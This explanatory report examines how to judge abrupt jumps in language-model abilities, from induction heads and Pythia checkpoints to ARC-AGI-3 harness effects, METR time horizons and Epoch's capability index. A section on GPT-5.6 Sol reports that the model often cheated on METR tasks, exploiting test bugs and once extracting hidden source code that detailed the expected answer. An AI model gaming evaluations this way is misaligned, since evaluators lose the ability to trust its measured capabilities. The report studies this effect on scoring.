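The classic case in language models involves induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Each attention layer contains several heads, each with its own pattern of weights over the earlier tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the token before it. The induction head uses these marks to find the token that followed "cat" last time, and copies it.

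Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, which shows how much the extra text helps. This is a broader measure than a model's success with worked examples. They followed 34 transformers through training. Every language model with more than one layer formed induction heads during a short period early in training, and gained most of its in-context learning in the same period. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training loss.

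Timing alone is weak evidence that induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning, because many things change early in training. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture in ways that affected whether and when induction heads could form, and the gain shifted to match. In small models they also removed the heads after training, which greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they call the evidence preliminary and indirect. The evidence that induction heads form abruptly is much stronger than the evidence that they produce most in-context learning in large models.

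Removing a component at several checkpoints can show that a model has changed its method. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small two-layer model on a task that requires induction. Cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the same connection had helped reduce the loss.

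Context length affects when a jump occurs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified model, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples the time. Changing the context length between models could therefore shift a jump even if everything else stays the same.

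*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study led by Angelica Chen, examined BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. According to a summary by Baherwani and colleagues, the study found that BERT learned abruptly when particular attention heads picked up syntactic structure. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that this attention pattern can appear within a short window, after the model has learned simpler correlations.

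### Random timing in Pythia, and an ability moved to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues looked for such changes in ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes. In addition to the counting task described earlier, they tested three abilities: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out that a sentence about John giving something to Mary should end in "Mary". The last ability was often missing from most runs, even in models about the size of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

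Runs of the same size acquired an ability at very different training steps, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. In each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Because probability is a continuous score, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump.

They then tested whether attention patterns were responsible:

1. They took the first checkpoint that gave the correct answer and the checkpoint just before it.
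2. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded the attention weights of each head.
3. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replaced the attention weights of one head with the recorded ones. Everything else in the earlier model stayed as it was.
4. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, and then replaced the top 16 together.

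Replacing the patterns of these 16 heads recovered most of the ability, and replacing fewer recovered less. On the counting task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model should copy. In the sentence about John and Mary, a head that had put much of its weight on "John" moved most of it to "Mary".

So the earlier model could already do most of the remaining work, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The experiment shows this only for the checkpoint immediately before the leap. Copying the patterns into earlier checkpoints would show when the rest of the model became able to use them. Each recorded pattern also depends on what the later model computed in the layers below that head, so the improvement may have begun in those layers.

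The recovery figure is probably somewhat too high, because Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads using the same prompt on which they measured recovery. In each 410-million-parameter run, they chose from about 120 to 270 candidates, after excluding heads whose attention to the first token had grown at every position. Choosing the heads on one prompt and measuring recovery on another would be a fairer test, and 16 randomly chosen heads would be a useful comparison.

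Using one prompt per task is a bigger limitation. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the copying task, the same model solved them at different training steps. Accuracy averaged over many prompts could therefore rise gradually even if the probability on each prompt jumps. The prompts did share some heads. In seven runs at 410 million parameters, the sets of 16 heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average (heads in both sets as a share of heads in either), compared with 5% for random sets. But the overlap ranged from 7% to 46%, so in some runs the two prompts shared few heads.

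They also trained small transformers on artificial tasks, which let them control the correct attention pattern exactly. In one task, the model reads 16 random bits and writes 16 more, each of which depends on three of the original bits. Total loss stayed flat for long stretches between sharp drops, and each drop came when the model learned which three bits mattered for one output. In the drop they examined most closely, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the right bits.

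Pushing the heads towards the correct pattern from the start removed the plateaus. In a harder version with eight relevant bits per output, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with this push succeeded in under 1,000. On a second task, longer inputs made the plateau longer in ordinary training, but with the push it lasted about 100 steps at every input length.

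These experiments support the view that attention is the bottleneck on tasks that mostly consist of finding the relevant part of the input. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities they tested are elementary, that their largest Pythia model has 410 million parameters, and that their artificial patterns, unlike induction heads, depend on fixed positions. It is unknown whether sudden gains in programming or long reasoning have the same cause.

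### How smooth loss can contain sudden skills

If models learn skills abruptly, it may seem strange that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues offer an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which Baherwani and colleagues cite in support of their own results. It assumes that a model learns many separate skills, each of them all at once, and that some are useful far more often than others. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a simple form:

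remaining loss ≈ sum of pᵢ over all skills i not yet learned

where pᵢ is how often skill i is useful. In the invented example below, skill i accounts for 0.608 / i² of the loss that training can remove, and the model learns it at step 1,000 × i². Rarer skills therefore take proportionally longer.

| Step | Skills learned | Remaining loss (% of the starting value) | Score on skill 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
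| 1,000 | 1 | 39.2 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 24.0 | 0 |
| 16,000 | 4 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 64,000 | 8 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 81,000 | 9 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5.8 | 100 |

The model learns each skill in a single step, but the total loss approaches a power law in which quadrupling the number of steps halves the remaining loss. Skill 10 goes from 0 to 100% while the total loss falls by only 0.6 points. A drop that small would be easy to miss on a real loss curve. Induction heads left a visible bump because repetition is common in text, so the skill helps predict a large share of tokens.

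This arithmetic shows that smooth loss is compatible with skills that appear suddenly, but not that models learn this way. The total would also be smooth if every skill improved gradually, so distinguishing the two cases requires splitting the loss into parts. Olsson and colleagues recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens at every checkpoint, which lets researchers check whether a group of tokens improved together. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Sara Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that searches for such changes beneath a smooth curve without specifying the skills in advance.

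A search through many curves will turn up some drops that are noise, so the analyst should check whether new examples of the same kind also show a drop in another run.

### Ranking the evidence

If a jump remains after switching to a continuous score, the scoring rule is unlikely to have caused it. The jump may still be a chance result of a single training run.

Repeated runs can help confirm an abrupt change, but the jump may happen at a different step in each run. If ten runs jump at different steps, their average rises gradually and hides the jumps. Analysts should align the runs by when each one jumps before averaging them.

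An internal change at the same time as the jump is stronger evidence, particularly if the two shift together in time from run to run. If the jump and an unrelated internal change are each equally likely to fall in any of 20 gaps between checkpoints, the chance that they fall in the same gap is 1 in 20 for one run and 1 in 8,000 for all of three runs. Even so, a third change could be causing both.

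The best evidence comes from altering the component suspected of causing the jump, and the timing matters. Removing an attention head from a finished model shows that the model uses it, but not that the head's formation caused the jump, because the model may have come to depend on it later. Altering the component during training to shift, prevent or trigger the jump tests the cause directly. Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint gives evidence of intermediate strength, because it produces the ability early but doesn't change how the model learns.

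| Case | Continuous score | Repetition | Internal change | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking (Nanda and colleagues) | Test loss drops | Five seeds | The mechanism forms first, and the leap comes as memorized answers disappear | Training without regularization prevents the leap |
| Induction heads (Olsson and colleagues) | Loss late in a passage drops | Models of many sizes | Heads form during the leap | A different architecture moves the leap |
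| Pythia tasks (Baherwani and colleagues) | Probability of the correct token leaps | Ten seeds per size, at varying steps | Attention patterns change during the leap | Copied patterns produce the ability one checkpoint early |

All three cases involve simple skills that researchers could trace inside the model. A jump in a complex skill may be just as real but lack the last two kinds of evidence because nobody has found the component responsible for the skill.

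### Does "phase transition" fit?

Many papers call these leaps phase transitions, a term from physics. When water boils, interactions among a vast number of molecules make its density (the order parameter) change abruptly as the temperature (the control parameter) crosses a critical value. In theory, a truly sharp break exists only in an infinitely large system, and in finite systems the curve is steep but smooth. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes this in its definition of a candidate for emergence, which requires smooth finite curves that approach a limit with a sharp change.

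Physicists test for a phase transition with finite-size scaling, which checks whether the change sharpens predictably as the system grows. For language models, an analyst could measure the width of a jump at several model sizes, using many random seeds at each size. If the width halved with every tenfold increase in model size, the jump would be approaching a true discontinuity. If the width stayed the same, the model would have a threshold but not a phase transition in the physical sense.

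Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found a phase transition in a model with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it on Shakespeare one character at a time, with five seeds, and generated text at different points over 600 epochs. They counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. They report that several statistics changed together between epochs 230 and 250 while the loss curve remained smooth. The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

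Their main statistic is weaker than it looks. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and calculated

dispersion = variance of the count / mean of the count

Early in training, dispersion was high for correct words and low for incorrect ones, and later this reversed. Hong and Hong interpret the reversal as a reorganization of how the model forms words. But the counts of correct and incorrect words in a window always add up to 21, so they have the same variance, and the rarer kind of word must have the higher dispersion. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, dispersion is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. A model that improved smoothly from 5% to 90% correct words would show the same reversal.

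This doesn't explain the brief peak in the variety of incorrect words, which may reflect a real change in how the model combines letters. The change also seems to last longer than 20 epochs. Hong and Hong describe the model at step 300 as still approaching the transition, and the growth in its correct vocabulary speeds up between steps 250 and 400. They used one model size, measured nothing inside the model, and left finite-size scaling to future work. They have continuous scores and repeated runs, but neither of the two stronger kinds of evidence in the ranking above.

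Another problem is that their control parameter is the training step, which marks a moment in a process that is still under way. Physicists usually set a temperature and let the system settle before they measure it. Hong and Hong cite a review in which Bahri and colleagues caution that, for this reason, the term is a metaphor. The amount of data or the strength of weight decay would be a better control parameter, since a researcher can fix either one and train until the model stops changing.

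The label has more support in simplified cases. Hong and Hong describe a theory of grokking by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, who derived a transition between memorizing and generalizing states in a two-layer network. Simulations showed hysteresis, in which the switch back happens at a different point from the switch forward, as in many physical transitions. The sudden recall of invented biographies, described in an earlier section, also has a proper control parameter, which is the biographies' share of the text.

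From a single run, an analyst can report an abrupt change and the two training steps it happened between. Calling it a phase transition also implies that the change would get sharper in larger models, which one run can't test.

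## Jumps in trends across commercial models of undisclosed size

Outside analysts can't run these experiments on most commercial models because the developers withhold the checkpoints, the training runs and often the parameter count. The analysts have only a series of scores, the models' release dates and the settings the tester used.

### Release date as an axis

Two models released three months apart may differ in size, training text, reinforcement learning, tools and how much reasoning they write before answering. Any of these differences could cause a jump in scores between them. A plot against release date can therefore show that scores started to rise faster, but not why, or whether an ability appears at a particular size.

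Uneven gaps between releases can create false jumps, just as uneven gaps between model sizes do, so the analyst should divide each gain by the number of months between the two releases.

Plots of the best score so far can also mislead, because they stay flat until a new model sets a record. On average, such a line lags behind the true trend by half the usual time between releases. Suppose the best model improves by one point a month. If releases go from yearly to every two months, the average lag shrinks from six points to one, so the line rises an extra five points even though the rate of progress hasn't changed. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI, guards against this by repeating its analysis with straight lines between successive records.

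An index that combines many benchmarks can replace the date on the horizontal axis, much as loss does for open models. The index should exclude the benchmark under study, because otherwise a jump on that benchmark would also move the model along the axis.

### ARC-AGI-3: two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, found that people can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so a model earns less for finishing a level if it uses many actions.

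When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper. The original version listed a best score of 0.37%, by a Gemini model. In ARC Prize's July results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under two different harnesses.

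The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and with it a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
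|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are each the best of six reasoning-effort settings. Under the Provider Adapter, scores differ little between settings, and the differences may be noise, since ARC Prize gives no error bars. Under the Standard harness, the same model scores from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting, with a dip at low effort that ARC Prize does not explain. Higher effort did not always cost more. The Standard run with maximum reasoning cost $26,098, about half as much as the $49,791 run with no reasoning.

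News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Of the 92.1-point difference, 54.9 points are the gain between models under the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from the change of harness.

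OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already measured the harness effect on Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the conversation instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize's September results show an effect in the same direction. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so using the same harness for every model can still favor some over others.

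The gain over time appears under both kinds of harness. With its reasoning retained, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the hidden ones. The hidden games don't seem easier, since Sol's official score was lower on them than on the public games.

ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". To test this claim, the table below converts the Standard scores to log odds, which spread out scores near 0% and 100%. Astra was the first model for which ARC Prize reported scores from both harnesses, so the earlier official scores should be compared with its 62.7%.

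| Model | Release in 2026 | Score (%) | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 0.5 | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 0.4 | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8 | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7 | 0.5 |

Measured this way, the record rose by 0.8 a month between February and July and only slightly faster, by 1.0 a month, between July and September. OpenAI's models gained 3.0 from GPT-5.5 to Sol and 3.0 from Sol to Astra, although the raw gains were 7 and 55 percentage points. An analyst who expected the same gain per release would have forecast 64% for Astra, and one who expected the same gain per day would have forecast 44%. The first forecast is close to the actual 62.7%, but this is weak evidence of steady progress because it relies on only three scores and a conversion chosen afterwards, and the score measures efficiency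 rather than a chance of success.

Scores on single games may still jump. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Counting the levels each model finished, however inefficiently, would show whether the efficiency score missed earlier progress, but not how much each developer had trained its model on similar games.

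### How METR turns success rates into hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without supervision, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if nobody has a reliable time.
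2. The AI model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

An h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 roughly match METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. They give a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon is only 71 minutes. Because the curve is so shallow, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the model solved 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same β, its 50% horizon would be 17 hours.

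The hours in a time horizon measure how long people take, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for 12 hours. METR (2026) warns in a January note on the measure's limits that many people overstate its precision.

### Three doubling times from one table

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) updated its estimates with a larger set of tasks. How fast the horizon doubles depends on which models the trend line includes:

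| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

If growth were steadily exponential, all three start dates would give the same doubling time apart from noise. The shorter recent times suggest that growth sped up, but the later trends also use fewer models, and METR gives no interval for the 89-day doubling time. Someone who starts the line in 2024 because the curve looks steeper there has chosen a break point after seeing the data. Another year of growth from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours would lead to 19, 37 or 92 hours, depending on the start date.

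The choice of tasks also changes the trend. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, although it had measured human times for only five of those 31. On the new set, the estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The doubling time calculated from these two models therefore fell from 187 to 148 days.

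METR switched harnesses at the same time, but this mattered far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Three models attempted the new tasks under both harnesses, and their horizons barely differed. For example, OpenAI o3's horizon was 116 minutes under the old harness and 119 under the new one.

### The March 2026 correction

Two months later, in a post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explained a mistake in the curve fitting. A penalty on steep curves had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, this moved the point where the curve crosses 50% too far to the right. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

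A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If it grew gradually from nothing in early 2024, it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time only to about 93 days. Other defensible choices move the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 further:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
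| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |

The second row shows that, oddly, the method would give a model a shorter horizon if it did better on easy tasks. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so removing them makes the curve steeper and it crosses 50% earlier.

The last row mostly reflects a few machine learning tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0 to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the gap shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. All these horizons fall within the original confidence interval. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

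### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

The scoring rule had a much larger effect in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The last column below compares each result with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, using the two models' release dates.

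| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No growth |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 60 days |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Under 34 days |

The same test runs therefore show either a plateau or the fastest growth on record, depending on one scoring decision. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its tasks all take people 30 hours or less, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the two larger figures come from extending the curve well past the data.

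Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring whether the model does the work it was given. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. The best check would be to close the loopholes and repeat the tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index support this judgment: Sol scored 161.1, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released 11 weeks earlier, scored 161.7.

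### How Epoch builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number based on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It uses the S-shaped formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described earlier, to compare models with no benchmarks in common.

Suppose models A and B score 50% and 88% on an easy benchmark, and models B and C score 12% and 50% on a hard one. If both benchmarks have the same steepness, B is 2 above A in log odds and C is 2 above B. C is therefore 4 above A, even though they share no benchmark. Epoch fits all the capabilities and difficulties together, then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

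*General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions. Ten points at one level may not represent the same gain in ability as ten points at another, so a bend in the index could come partly from the scale.

### Finding a break in April 2024

To look for a speed-up, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It fitted two joined lines to them and tried 5,000 dates for the join. The errors were smallest with the join at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

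AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalize extra constants, favoured the joined lines over a single line. When Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, AIC favoured the joined lines in 90% of the samples and BIC in about 80%. This is fairly good evidence against a constant rate, though the penalties may not fully account for the search over 5,000 dates.

The evidence for the date is much weaker. The date's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch also did not compare the joined lines with a smooth exponential curve, and the search would have returned a single best date even if progress had sped up gradually.

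### What other curves fit

In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted scores up to six months ahead. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on the index, METR's time horizon and a combined maths score. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

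The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers may not have trained them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The other three measures lean towards maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

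Reasoning models may still have caused the April 2024 bend, even though OpenAI released the first ones five months later. Joined lines can't show a sudden step, so they have to bend early to reach the higher level in time. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines, rising 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, with the second line starting 4.7 points above the first. These two lines meet in early February 2024 if extended backwards.

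But progress among non-reasoning models also sped up. Their record score rose by only 0.3 points in the year to February 2024, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, and by 11 points in the following year, so reasoning models don't account for the whole speed-up. The flat first year depends heavily on GPT-4's score of 126.2, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. If its true score were 122, the first year's gain would be 4.5 points, which would still leave a smaller speed-up.

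### Whether later data support the speed-up

The faster rate has lasted. The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 lie close to a straight line, with no sign of a return to 6 points a year or of further acceleration.

GPT-6 Astra's score is a test of Epoch's trend on new data. The trend, based on scores downloaded on 1 September 2026, predicted that a record set two days later would score 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch's page on Astra gives it 167, less than two points above the trend, although ARC Prize described the model as a step-function change. Both results can be right, because one test can jump while an average over dozens of tests rises steadily. Epoch's index may also give little weight to the skill that ARC-AGI-3 measures.

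The same forecast gives an interval of 166.2 to 176.3 for a record set on 31 December 2026. A score above 176.3 would suggest another speed-up, although about one record in 20 should exceed that limit even if the trend continues unchanged.

### What an outside analyst can conclude

Without the developer's data, an analyst can still show that one released system outscores another under stated settings by more than noise would produce. Testing old and new models under both harnesses separates the gain between models from the effect of the harness. This requires the old models to remain available, and METR could not re-test some models because their developers had withdrawn them. With enough releases, an analyst can also show that the rate of progress changed, though the date of the change may be uncertain by a year or more.

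The cause is much harder to identify. Epoch notes that reasoning text, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing per answer all arrived within a few months, so even an exact break date could not separate their effects. Separating them would require versions of one model trained with and without each change. Release dates also can't show whether a slightly smaller model would have scored halfway between two others, whether a second training run would have reached the same score, or how long a developer had the ability in-house before release.

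Access to a developer's systems helps, but the public still has to rely on the evaluator. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but says the evaluation should not count as formal oversight.

A more recent example is METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, dated 5 November 2026. According to Globaia, METR estimated that progress there had about doubled. METR's figure for the benchmark trend, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models, which a plot by release date would have left out. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions on it. METR concluded that the public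 has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.
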